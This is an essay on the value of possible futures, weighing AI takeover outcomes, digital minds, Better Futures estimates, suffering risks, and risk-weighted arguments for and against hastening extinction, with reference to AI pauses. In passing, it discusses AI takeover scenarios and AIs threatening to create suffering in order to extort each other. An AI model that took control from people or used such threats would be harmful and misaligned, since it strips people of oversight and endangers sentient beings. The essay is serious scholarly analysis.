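A single score for AI control averages over very different futures. For example, unconscious machinery might fill the universe after everyone has died. Alternatively, AIs that are indifferent to humans might let them die out, but there would be as many AI minds as in a flourishing future, all of them contented. In a third case, ten billion people live safely on Earth under AI rule for a million years, and the machines do nothing of value elsewhere.

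| World | Score on the total view | Score counting only people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| Unconscious machinery | 0 | 0 |
| Contented AIs, no humans | about 1 | 0 |
| Safe but powerless humans | about 0.0000000001 | perhaps 0.9 |

The world of powerless humans scores so low on the total view because its million years would contain 10¹⁴ good lives, compared with 10²⁴ in Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate. The same world would score close to 1 if humanity would have stayed on Earth anyway. The world of contented AIs would score below 1 if they were less happy than the minds in a flourishing future, and could score above 1 if they were happier.

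Even the machinery's score of 0 depends on the universe being otherwise empty. A reader of Christiano's essay pointed out that if other planets would have produced valuable civilisations, an expanding AI with no moral worth could destroy or displace them. That outcome would be worse than a nuclear war that killed every human but did not affect the rest of the galaxy.

It is harder to say how much people lose by being powerless. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that superintelligent rule need not feel like coercion, since people already live under the laws of physics without feeling that physics makes their choices for them. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a ruling AI, unlike the laws of physics, could withdraw its protection at any time, and people who came to want a different kind of society could not insist on it. A score of 0.9 means accepting up to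 a 10 per cent chance of extinction to get human control back. Someone who cares a great deal about self-government would accept a higher risk and so give a lower score.

Suppose two people think that a takeover has a 60 per cent chance of producing the machinery, a 20 per cent chance of the contented AIs and a 20 per cent chance of the powerless humans. The first holds the total view and expects the AIs to be somewhat less happy than humans would be. She values their world at 0.8, so her score for AI control is 0.16. The second counts only people now alive, and his score is 0.18. They would agree about most delays, but new evidence could make them disagree. If they learned that AI systems would probably spare humanity, and moved 20 percentage points from the machinery to the powerless humans, his score would double to 0.36 and hers would hardly change. Evidence that AI systems would be conscious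 and content would raise her score but not his.

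## Posthuman, digital and merely adequate futures

In the three-outcome example, humanity flourishes, loses control to AI or dies out, so averting the two disasters is enough to reach the top score of 1. But people who stay in charge could redesign their bodies, copy their minds onto computers, create vast numbers of artificial minds, or settle for a comfortable life on Earth. Few people would call all of these outcomes catastrophes, but some may be worth far less than 1.

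### What continues and what ends

Posthuman futures differ in how much of present-day humanity they preserve. Enhanced humans might have engineered genes or brain implants, but they would still have human parents and a human history. Uploads would inherit the pasts of the people they were copied from. Newly created digital minds would have no human past, though they might learn from human writing. The most radical option is to deliberately hand the future to AI. Daniel Faggella, who founded the market research firm Emerj, uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI so capable and so valuable in its own right that people should be glad to let it decide the future.

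| Kind of future | Persons | Culture | Values | Species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced humans | Continue | Mostly continues | Mostly continue | Arguably continues |
| Uploads | Disputed | Continues | Continue at first | Ends |
| New digital minds alongside humans | Continue | Both groups share it | Depend on design | Continues |
| Worthy successors instead of humans | End | Successors keep what they like | Depend on design | Ends |

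For anyone who cares only about people now alive, the value of uploading depends mainly on whether an upload is the same person as the original. If the scan destroys the brain and the copy is a new person with the original's memories, universal uploading would kill everyone now alive, and the copies would not realise it. Parfit thought that a copy with the same memories, character and plans preserves what matters in survival, even if it is not strictly the same person. Someone who expects 40 more years as a human or 1,000 as an upload, and cares only about expected years, should upload if the chance of surviving the process is above 4 per cent. Bostrom's surgery calculation has the same form, and the same objections apply.

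On the total view, continuity has no value in itself, since happy strangers count as much as happy descendants. Philosophical conservatives would regret the loss of the species or its culture even if the replacements were happier. Values matter on almost every view, at least as a means, because successors who care about welfare are more likely to create it. The future could still go badly even if persons, culture and the species all survived. But human values include cruelty as well as kindness, so preserving them unchanged is also a doubtful aim.

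A handover to worthy successors depends on getting those values right. Unlike a takeover, it would have people's consent and, ideally, follow the kind of testing that Bentham's Bulldog proposes. But some people would refuse, and a majority's consent does not obviously entitle it to end the species on their behalf. The prospect of a handover is also not a reason to hurry, since a successor built in a race is less likely to be worthy.

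### Gradual change and sudden replacement

Suppose parents choose small genetic improvements for their children, and after twenty generations their descendants have little in common with anyone alive today. Then suppose the same beings are created in laboratories within a year, while everyone alive agrees to have no children. The two futures may end with equal welfare. In the slow version, though, children grow up among the people they replace, and each generation can stop if it dislikes the results. In the fast version, one generation makes an irreversible decision, perhaps because of a mistaken theory about what makes a mind valuable.

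Slow change can still lead to a future that nobody would have chosen. If each generation keeps 95 per cent of what the previous one valued, 36 per cent is left after 20 generations and 8 per cent after 50. Whether that is a loss depends on what replaces the rest, since people who gave up their ancestors' belief in slavery, for example, did not make the future worse.

Digital minds could multiply so fast that they replace humans suddenly, without anyone planning it. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people for *Futures with Digital Minds*, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. They defined digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 90 per cent chance that such minds are possible, a 20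 per cent chance that one exists by 2030, and a 50 per cent chance by 2050. The median answers also suggested that if the first digital mind arrived by 2040, digital minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years.

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, gives similarly large estimates, with possibly hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. He counts systems that appear to have traits such as stable goals, personality and intelligence, whether or not they feel anything, and his estimates span several orders of magnitude. He expects demand for such systems, rather than computing power, to limit their number.

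A large digital population would add to the value of the future only if its members had good lives. Caviola and Saad's survey asked participants to forecast the total welfare of digital minds ten years after the first one exists. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), the median answer was 5 and the mean was 4.4. A fifth of participants expected total welfare to be negative. Optimists thought that developers could design minds that enjoy their work, and that happier systems might sell better. Pessimists expected owners to treat digital minds as tools. The median forecast was that only 30 per cent of citizens would support civil rights for digital minds. The sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important, so the participants' reasons are more informative than their numerical forecasts.

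### A pleasant world with a low score

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues that humanity could avoid every catastrophe and still achieve only a small fraction of the value within its reach. He puts the chance of surviving this century, without extinction or permanent loss of control, above 80 per cent. He expects a surviving world to achieve less than 10 per cent of the value of the best feasible futures. If the figures are taken as exactly 80 and 10 per cent, expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 of the best feasible value. Guaranteeing survival would raise it by 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it by 0.72, or 36 times as much. Improving the quality of surviving futures from 10 to 12.5 per cent would add as much value as guaranteeing survival.

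These figures measure how much better the future could be, not how easy it would be to improve. MacAskill concedes that improving good futures is probably harder than preventing disasters, and claims only that the two deserve broadly similar priority.

MacAskill's estimate of 10 per cent is surprising given how good survival might be. With Fin Moorhouse, he describes a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion people live at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial minds suffer very little. Anyone who scores this world below one half must prefer a coin toss between the best future and extinction, and most people would surely refuse that gamble. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that contented inhabitants could overlook enormous moral failures, much as earlier societies overlooked the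 wrongness of slavery.

| Decision | A grave mistake on some views | A grave mistake on others |
|---|---|---|
| Population size | A few superb lives take the place of many good ones | Vast numbers of mediocre lives take the place of a few superb ones |
| Status of digital minds | Humans own them and use them as they like | Digital minds get the vote, soon outnumber humans and abandon human values |
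| Idea of a good life | Blissful machines have no friendship, knowledge or freedom | Rich, striving lives use resources that could have produced far more pleasure |
| Distant galaxies | Settlers destroy a cosmic wilderness | People leave barren rock where billions could have flourished |

Often no option is acceptable on every reasonable view. Wealth would not settle these disputes, because each mistake could happen even if nearly everyone got what they wanted.

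MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the effects of such mistakes multiply. In their toy model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, each averages one half, so the expected product is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile has a value of 0.48, and only about 1.5 per cent of futures reach half of that. One bad factor is enough to ruin a future that does well on all the others. They compare this to a person who has good health, friends and money, but whose severe depression spoils nearly everything.

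The low result depends on letting each factor fall to zero. If the worst possible mistake on any issue only halved the future's value, each factor would range from 0.5 to 1, and the expected product of five would be about 0.24, nearly eight times as high. This assumption seems more plausible for some mistakes, such as banning a valuable good, than for others, such as filling the universe with machines that feel nothing.

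The result also depends on the factors being independent. If the five original factors always rose and fell together, the expected product would be 1/6, more than five times as high as before, even though no factor would be better on average. Institutions that are generally good at finding and correcting mistakes could link the factors in this way. But if the future can fail in a hundred separate ways, fixing one of them still leaves it almost worthless.

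### Does value keep growing with resources?

If value rises in proportion to resources, common-sense utopia is worth almost nothing compared with the best possible future, because it occupies only one of the 10²² star systems that MacAskill and Moorhouse think humanity could affect. A 0.001 per cent chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, would be at least 10¹⁷ times as good as a guarantee of that utopia.

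Many people would take this as a reason to reject proportional value and suppose that value has an upper limit. Let *r* be the amount of good, measured in common-sense utopias, and let value be *r*/(*r* + 1). One utopia then scores 0.5, nine score 0.9, and a billion score almost 1. Under this formula, nobody should trade a guaranteed utopia for less than an even chance of anything better.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a limit on value rarely makes a near-best future easy to reach. One reason is that the limit may apply to the universe as a whole. Suppose alien civilisations have already produced a million utopias. The first human utopia would then add about a trillionth to the total, and the second almost exactly as much, so the value humans add would again be roughly proportional to the number of utopias they create.

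The limit could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. The result then depends on whether goods and bads have separate limits. Suppose they do, and a civilisation fills all but one of 10²² stars with wonderful lives and the last with equally intense misery. The good scores almost 1 and the misery −0.5, so the total is only about 0.5. Subtracting bads from goods before applying the formula avoids this result, but then a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by a larger number of happy ones, would score 0, and adding a utopia around one more star would raise the total to 0.5.

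These are good objections to the formulas, but weaker objections to the ordinary judgement behind them. Someone who would happily settle for common-sense utopia might judge a civilisation mainly by how well its members typically live, with a modest bonus for size, rather than by adding up the value at each star. Misery around one star among 10²² would then hardly matter. A drawback of this view is that it can make the value of creating new people depend on how well distant strangers live.

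The choice between these views affects what would make a pause valuable. If a common-sense utopia is close to the limit of value, the main ways humanity could lose value are extinction, takeover and other disasters. If value is proportional to resources, a pause that made settlers slightly wiser about what to build across the galaxies could be worth more than one that slightly reduced the risk of extinction.

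### Could good values win anyway?

Even if very few possible futures are near-best, people might deliberately bring one about. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best course over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, responds with the example of an immortal world dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

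A better argument for convergence is that growing wealth eventually satisfies people's desires for themselves but need not exhaust their wish to do good. Suppose someone gets ln *x* units of satisfaction from spending *x* on herself and 0.001 × *y* from giving *y* to moral causes. She spends on herself until another unit of spending adds only 0.001 units of satisfaction, which happens at 1,000 units, and gives away the rest. With a million units, she gives 99.9 per cent to moral causes, even though her moral motive is weak.

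*Beyond Existential Risk* grants that vast wealth may go to such open-ended aims, but points out that these aims can be mistaken. For example, a devout society might build endless temples to its god. Selfish aims can also be open-ended when people compete to be the richest, since only one person can be.

Trade between groups with different values could prevent much of the loss that their disagreement would otherwise cause. Suppose two groups each control half of the galaxies. One wants as many happy lives as possible, while the other wants a single galaxy of traditional communities and has little use for the rest. The second group could give up nearly all of its share in return for protection and a few favours, and both would get almost everything they wanted. If the second group instead wants temples in as many galaxies as possible, little trade is possible and each side keeps about half.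 Another danger is that a ruthless group could threaten to create whatever the others most hate unless they meet its demands.

Trade therefore helps most when some people have good values and the others are easily satisfied, and much less when nobody with power cares about what is valuable.

### Changes of course short of catastrophe

Bostrom proposed "Maxipok", a rule of thumb that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. The rule works well if futures are either nearly worthless or nearly ideal. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that a wide range of intermediate futures is likely, partly because groups with different values may divide up space. If a tenth of all resources go to the best uses and the rest produce little value, the future achieves about a tenth of its potential. Slightly increasing that share would be valuable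 even if it didn't prevent any catastrophe.

The paper separates these two ways of doing good. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, with subscript *b* for doing nothing and *x* for some action. The action changes expected value by

(*P*ₓ − *P*ᵦ) × *K*ᵦ + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*ᵦ).

The first term is the benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe, and the second is the benefit from a better future afterwards. In the paper's example, terrorists with bioweapons pose a 1 per cent risk of extinction. A strong world government would eliminate the risk but make the future permanently 5 per cent worse, through authoritarian control and a loss of cultural diversity. With *K*ᵦ at 1, the terms are +0.01 and −0.05, so the government's expected harm exceeds its expected benefit, but following maxipok would still mean choosing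 it.

The comparison assumes that the loss of 5 per cent lasts. Sceptics think that preventing extinction is the only dependable way to affect the far future, because extinction is permanent and most political changes fade. The paper offers two reasons to expect lasting effects. AGI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because digital guardians can store backups and check that copies still have the original goals. Star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, so whoever settles them first could keep them. Earlier events can influence who writes the constitution or sends the settlers. For example, a dictator who would otherwise rule for ten years might stay in power until AGI makes the regime permanent.

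*Beyond Existential Risk* rates such a lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. This is a judgement about unprecedented technology, and a reader who doubts it should give less weight to the second term.

### What a pause could do to the surviving world

By the same formula, a pause could be worth more for its effect on institutions than for preventing a takeover. The first row below uses MacAskill's round numbers, but the effects of the pause are invented.

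| Effect of the pause | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value if humanity avoids it | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 80% | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| Lower risk only | 82% | 0.100 | 0.082 |
| Lower risk, better institutions | 82% | 0.110 | 0.090 |
| Lower risk, worse institutions | 82% | 0.095 | 0.078 |
| Higher risk, worse institutions | 79% | 0.095 | 0.075 |

In the third row, better institutions contribute about four times as much as lower risk. In the fourth, slightly worse institutions more than cancel the benefit of lower risk. A pause that raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80 to 82 per cent stops being worthwhile if it makes the surviving future more than 2.4 per cent worse. That limit is the same whether the surviving future would score 0.1 or 0.9, but a future that scores 0.1 has far more room to improve.

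Governments could use the time gained by slowing AI to decide what protection digital minds should have, to spread control over AGI among several countries, or to agree on a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists international limits on computing power among the ways to gain time for such decisions. But slowing AI would not by itself improve institutions. Enforcing a pause might require intrusive surveillance that governments later keep, and a country that ignored the pause could set the terms for everyone else. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance abruptly when it ended, leaving institutions less time to adapt.

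Experts on digital minds lean towards delaying the creation of such minds, which is a narrower question than whether to slow AI. Caviola and Saad asked them whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good or bad, leaving aside whether anyone could enforce it, which is one of the strongest objections to any pause. On a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), the median of 65 answers was 5, and only eight participants considered it bad. Supporters wanted time to learn how to recognise digital minds and give them good lives, and some thought a moratorium would require a wider slowdown of AI. Opponents worried that society would lose the chance to learn from a few early digital minds and would then face enormous numbers at once, or that a temporary ban would become permanent.

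During *Existential Choices Debate Week* in March 2025, readers of the EA Forum, a website for the effective altruism movement, voted on whether extra effort would do more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction or by improving the futures in which "we" survive. The vote is a poor guide to opinion on that choice because participants understood the question differently. The organisers defined "we" as intelligent life originating on Earth, so it did not count as extinction if AI killed all humans and survived. Work to prevent a takeover therefore belonged mostly on the side of improving the future. In the *Discussion Thread*, one voter said he had ignored the definition because it changed the ordinary meaning of the statement being voted on.

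The voters' reasons are more useful. Several who favoured preventing extinction thought that extinction is certain to last, whereas nobody knows how to reliably improve the far future. Those on the other side replied that plenty of people already fear extinction, while few are planning for a world with AGI. Some also doubted that the future would be good if people treated digital minds like farm animals. One participant was uneasy about shaping the future beyond preventing extinction, because visions that seemed harmless a century ago would look bad today.

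MacAskill shares that unease about grand visions and proposes aiming for a starting point he calls "viatopia". There, the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can thrive, and people reflect carefully before making major decisions. This lets society work towards a near-best future without knowing in advance what it looks like. A pause would bring the world closer to viatopia if governments used it to keep options open and share power, but not if they enforced it with emergency powers they never gave up.

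## Futures with large-scale suffering

A modest utopia, or a safe life without power, may score far below 1 but is still better than nothing, while some possible futures are worse than nothing. An s-risk is a risk of suffering far beyond anything in history. Unlike extinction, it requires vast numbers of minds to go on existing. It is also far larger than an ordinary dystopia. A dictatorship that kept ten billion people wretched for a century would be a dystopia, but it would become an s-risk if it lasted a million years or spread to thousands of planets.

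Even a mostly happy future can meet the definition, because it concerns the amount of suffering and not its share. Suppose 10²⁴ people will live, which is Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, and 1 per cent of them live in agony. That is 10²² people in agony, nearly a hundred billion times as many as have ever lived. People who agree on these numbers can still disagree about whether such a future is worse than extinction.

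### How suffering could grow so large

Powerful agents could cause suffering on this scale without wanting to. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), expect future agents to create powerless beings as tools wherever that is useful. These might be animals raised for meat, robots with feelings, or simulated minds made for experiments and entertainment. Factory farming is a precedent, since its developers wanted cheap meat and had no wish to hurt animals. An AI that ran enormous computations to design machines or predict its rivals' behavior could cause similar harm if parts of those computations could feel. Nobody knows how well or badly such minds would fare by default. Evolution may have made animals' worst pains stronger than their best pleasures, but it would not have shaped minds designed from scratch.

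Other beings could suffer because nobody helps them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that for every human there are 10,000 vertebrates and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. Most small animals live very briefly and die painfully. Settlers who took wildlife to other planets or simulated whole ecosystems would multiply whatever suffering wild animals experience.

AIs in conflict could use the threat of suffering to extort each other. For example, an AI that wants a tenth of another's galaxies, and knows that the other cares about sentient minds, might threaten to create a trillion minds in agony unless it gets the galaxies. If the other AI gives in, nobody suffers. But it may refuse all such demands to avoid inviting more, and the first AI may then carry out its threat so that later victims take its threats seriously. Each policy makes some sense alone, but together they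 lead to a disaster that neither side wanted. Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more hopeful, because compromise usually benefits everyone and a civilisation that lasts long enough to settle space has probably learned to coordinate. But a civilisation could survive that long without learning to resist blackmail.

Cruelty is probably rarer than indifference, but it could do more harm with the same resources. A computer running minds designed to suffer would produce far more pain than one running useful minds whose welfare was neglected. If it produced a thousand times as much, devoting a thousandth of all resources to cruelty would do about as much harm as using the rest to run neglected minds. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect altruists to devote many more resources to creating blissful minds than sadists devote to creating tormented ones. Whether the bliss would outweigh the torment also depends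 on how good bliss is compared with how bad torment is.

### Weighing agony against joy

Futures worse than extinction score below 0, and the more weight suffering gets relative to happiness, the lower they score. The scores that follow assume that all the futures have the same population size, and that each suffering mind feels as bad as each happy mind feels good.

| Future | Suffering counts the same as happiness | Suffering counts ten times as much | No happiness outweighs extreme suffering |
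|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone flourishes | 1 | 1 | Better than extinction |
| 1% suffer extremely | 0.98 | 0.89 | Worse than extinction |
| 10% suffer extremely | 0.80 | −0.10 | Worse than extinction |
| Everyone suffers extremely | −1 | −10 | Worse than extinction |

The case for equal weights is that people accept pain for the sake of joy when they train for a marathon or bring up children, and it seems arbitrary to refuse the same exchange when the pain and the joy belong to different people. But equal weights also imply that enough mild happiness can make up for any suffering, however terrible. In the earlier example of the repugnant conclusion, the world of ten billion very happy people had a total welfare of one trillion. In another world, ten billion people live in torment at −100 each, while eleven trillion others have lives barely worth living, at 0.2 each. This world's total is 1.2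 trillion, so it ranks higher on the symmetric view. Philosophers call this the very repugnant conclusion, and many find it much harder to accept than Parfit's original, in which nobody has to suffer.

Giving suffering extra weight fits the common belief that relieving a person in agony is more urgent than delighting someone who is already content. But it is hard to justify a weight of ten over three or a thousand, and any finite weight still leads to the very repugnant conclusion once there are enough barely good lives. With a weight of ten, the ten billion tormented people count for minus ten trillion, and 56 trillion barely good lives are enough to make their world the better one again.

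A stricter view holds that no amount of happiness outweighs extreme suffering. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, a reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, considers whether a person would accept the worst conceivable torture in exchange for happiness of any amount and duration. Someone who would refuse this trade for themselves could hardly justify imposing it on strangers. The reply also acknowledges that people might refuse even while believing that a perfectly rational, self-interested pleasure-seeker would accept.

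The strict view needs a threshold at which suffering becomes extreme. If one pain outweighs all possible happiness and a very slightly milder pain does not, a barely noticeable difference in intensity has unlimited importance. The simplest version of the view also implies that a one-in-a-trillion chance of one person suffering extremely makes an otherwise perfect future worse than extinction. No gamble that risked the terrible future would then be acceptable, so that future would have no finite score, and expected value could not be used to compare it with anything else.

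Intuitions about the value of these futures are unreliable and could be biased in either direction. People cannot picture a trillion happy lives, so they may undervalue them. But they may also be too ready to believe that life is worth its pains. Evolution favours creatures that believe this, whether or not it is true, and cultures that believed otherwise would have had fewer children to pass the belief on to.

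### Is survival a good bet?

Given these dangers, preventing extinction might do more harm than good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz try to determine whether it does, adding up everyone's welfare and assuming that most future beings will live in space. Projecting the present world outwards does not give them a clear answer. Their model's total is positive if each being counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. An insect with 100,000 neurons counts for about a millionth of a human by the first measure and a thousandth by the second, and insects are so numerous that this difference makes the total negative.

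Brauner and Grosse-Holz base their main argument on what future agents will want. Those agents might share the values that people today would hold after careful reflection, care about entirely different things, or want precisely what people today would abhor. Shared values are fairly likely because future agents may also reflect, and irrelevant goals are fairly likely because values may drift at random. Exact opposition is improbable because it is only one of a vast number of possible sets of goals. If some agents try to create happy minds and hardly any try to create miserable ones, deliberate effort will tend to make the future better. Indifferent agents could still cause terrible side effects, so Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider the value of space settlement very uncertain, though probably positive. They quote Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering and doubts that humane values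 will control the far future when they have only mild control over the present.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz see limited reassurance in the common reply to such doubts, that humanity should survive first and let wiser descendants decide whether to settle space. Descendants wise enough to call off a bad settlement would probably settle space fairly well anyway, and cruel or indifferent rulers would not call it off. In their model, if the value of the future most likely lies between −0.9 and 0.9, the option to call off settlement is worth only about 0.07.

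Extinction might also leave room for another species on Earth to develop a civilisation, or for aliens to arrive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect people to like the results less than those of human settlement. This matters most to pessimists, who expect human settlement to cause net suffering. Suppose it would cause one unit. If others would settle the same region with probability *p* and cause *x* units, extinction leads to *px* units on average, so preventing extinction reduces suffering only if *px* is greater than 1. With a 25 per cent chance that others come, they would have to cause more than four times as much suffering as humans. Nobody has evidence about alien ethics that would support such a figure, and newcomers who took millions of years to evolve would also reach fewer galaxies.

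Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that work against pandemics and nuclear war also prevents lesser catastrophes, which could leave a poorer, more hostile world in which rivals race to build AI. They roughly estimate that the long-term benefit of preventing these lesser catastrophes is half that of preventing extinction itself. They conclude that reducing extinction risk is good on most views that judge actions by their consequences, and roughly neutral on the views most focused on suffering. They make an exception for misaligned AI, which they think people with almost any values should want to prevent, because such an AI would probably settle space itself and fill it with digital minds it did not care about.

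Critics who give suffering more weight accept much of this forecast but reject the conclusion. Future people may well share today's values, but those values include a strong attachment to spreading life, even if that causes some extreme suffering, so agreement between generations does not make the result good. Many people also believe that a valuable life needs a combination of things, such as friendship, knowledge and freedom, while pain is bad on its own. If that is right, chance and neglect will produce bad lives far more easily than good ones. This objection applies even for people who weigh happiness and suffering equally, although it matters less if a small group of altruists would deliberately create many good lives.

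These critics need not want extinction. Violence to bring it about would discredit efforts to reduce suffering, would betray everyone who has different values, and could create a ruined world where large-scale suffering is more likely. They draw the milder conclusion that people should work more on improving future lives and less on ensuring that there are any.

### A cautious rule that favours extinction

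So far, the danger of vast suffering has made extinction attractive only to people who weigh suffering heavily. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew reaches a similar result while weighing suffering and happiness equally. Longtermists give priority to the far future. Pettigrew accepts their view of what is good and changes only how they choose under uncertainty.

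He starts with a birdwatcher, Sheila, who enjoys each new species as much as the last. One nature reserve is certain to show her 49 new species. Another offers an even chance of 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, 50 against 49, but it seems quite reasonable for Sheila to choose the first. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory permits this. It arranges the outcomes from worst to best and gives each one the weight

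*R*(chance of doing at least this well) − *R*(chance of doing better).

If *R*(*x*) = *x*, the weights are the probabilities and the result is expected value. If *R*(*x*) = *x*ᵏ with *k* above 1, bad outcomes get more weight than their probabilities and good ones get less. At *k* = 1.5, the chance of 100 species has a weight of 0.5^1.5, or about 0.35, so Sheila would value the gamble as much as about 35 species for certain. Pettigrew calls this a moderate aversion to risk.

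He then applies the rule to four futures. A unit of value is one year of extraordinarily happy life. The long happy and long miserable futures each contain ten billion people for a billion years, so they are worth 10¹⁹ and −10¹⁹. The table lists his values and probabilities, along with the totals calculated from them for *k* = 1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-weighted | Contribution to expected value | Contribution to risk-weighted value |
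|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million | +100 trillion | +0.3 trillion |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | 99% | 98.5% | +0.1 trillion | +0.1 trillion |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million | −1 trillion | −1.5 trillion |
| Total | | | | +99 trillion | −1.1 trillion |

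In this choice, a donor takes Sheila's place and can do nothing, give to a charity that makes extinction less likely, or give to one that works for a peaceful end to humanity. Either charity changes the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the probabilities of the other three futures adjust in proportion. Under expected value, giving to the first charity gains about a billion units. Under the risk-weighted rule with *k* = 1.5, it loses about nine million, and giving to the second gains about as much.

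This happens mainly because the rule cuts the weight of the long happy future to about one three-hundredth of its probability. It raises the weight of the long miserable future by only half. A degree of risk aversion that looks moderate for a coin toss becomes extreme for a chance of one in 100,000. If the happy future remains 100 times as likely as the miserable one, a *k* of 1.5 favours extinction only when the happy future's probability is below about 1 in 10,000. At a *k* of 2, the limit is about 1 in 100. Someone who gives humanity a 10 per cent chance of a long and happy future can therefore be quite risk-averse and still want humanity to survive.

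Pettigrew finds that the result for *k* = 1.5 holds whatever the prior probability of extinction, but reverses if art, science and other achievements make the happy future more than about two and a half times as valuable. As the charities spend more of their money on improving surviving futures, a person with a *k* of 1.5 soon prefers to prevent extinction, while someone with a *k* of 2 may still favour hastening it.

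Pettigrew also offers a stronger argument, meant for people who do not mind risk themselves. In his example, the leader of eight roped climbers must decide, without asking them, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because someone who chooses for others and could seriously harm them should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people dislike risk, and future people probably will too. So even a donor who does not mind risk might have to choose cautiously on behalf of everyone the gift could affect.

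Pettigrew does not recommend any of this. He ends the 2022 version by admitting that he does not know what overall conclusion to draw, and he presents the article published in 2024 as "a challenge to longtermism", not as an argument for hastening extinction. A reader who finds the conclusion absurd can reject adding up pleasure and pain, the duty to produce the best consequences, or the cautious rule. Each of these assumptions also appears in arguments about a pause.

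### Where the argument breaks down

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, dispute every step of the argument that policy should be cautious because people are. They doubt that a decision-maker who is not someone's elected representative or legal proxy has much reason to adopt that person's attitude to risk. The climbers' case does not persuade them, because they think the leader should turn back simply to avoid exposing people to serious harm without their consent. Consent also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who agreed to it, even without knowing how the patient feels about risk in general.

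The non-identity problem creates a further difficulty because today's choices also affect how cautious future people will be. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a person who could have a child now or later. A child born now would grow up timid and have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life. A different child, born later, would grow up bold and would certainly have a satisfied life. Either choice would be wrong by the standards of the child it produces, because the timid child's standards favor waiting and the bold child's favor taking the gamble. A pause in AI development would raise the same problem on a much larger scale.

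Their most practical objection is that, even under the cautious rule, people who want to avoid a long miserable future can work directly against permanent tyranny or factory farming. Moving probability from misery to a mediocre or happy future is better than moving the same amount to extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. Hastening extinction could also make misery more likely. Almost nobody would agree to stop having children, so anyone seeking extinction would have to rely on war, engineered diseases or reckless AI development, and each of these could leave survivors in a worse world. For example, racing to build AI in the hope that it kills everyone might instead leave humanity alive under its control.

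The rule has another odd effect that matters for anyone who wants to delay AI in order to learn more. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two inhabited planets that will either both become utopias, with a probability of 70 per cent, or both become dystopias. Each utopia is worth 100, each dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0. With *k* = 2, humanity considers the gamble not worth taking. It can die out now, or wait for a technology with an even chance of working that would let it prevent the gamble on the other planet as well. Dying out now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, even though waiting offers a chance to prevent the very risk that is unacceptable under the rule. This happens because waiting adds a middle outcome, in which both planets are empty, and this takes more weight from the best result than from the worst. A cautious rule of this kind can therefore penalise delay, even though most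 people would consider delay cautious.

### Whether slowing AI helps

A slowdown could affect large-scale suffering by changing who controls the future and what they do with it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose people have an 80 per cent chance of keeping control, and the chance of large-scale suffering is 5 per cent if they do and 10 per cent if AI takes over. The total chance is then 6 per cent. A slowdown that moves two percentage points from takeover to human control lowers it to 5.9 per cent. If the slowdown also lets people reduce the chance under human control from 5 to 4 per cent, the total falls to about 5.1 per cent. If it instead makes human government harsher and raises that chance to 6 per cent, the total rises to about 6.7 per cent. In this example, how people use the time affects the total much more than the two-point drop in the chance of takeover.

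People could use the extra time from slowing AI to reduce the risk of large-scale suffering. Researchers might learn to recognise suffering in digital minds before companies create billions of them, as supporters of a moratorium in Caviola and Saad's survey hoped. Governments might agree on rules against threatening to create suffering, and developers might train AI systems to bargain without such threats. One contribution to *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong*, an online discussion, lists conflict, polarisation and unsafe AI development as dangers that people focused on reducing suffering also want to limit, especially AI development that ignores possible conflict between AI systems or their operators.

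A badly managed slowdown could increase the same dangers. If one bloc of countries pauses and another does not, the first may later rush to catch up, and both may build systems designed for coercion. The surveillance used to enforce a pause could also help a police state survive until AI makes it permanent, which could turn an ordinary dystopia into an s-risk. An agreement among the main rivals is much safer than a slowdown that each fears the others will break.

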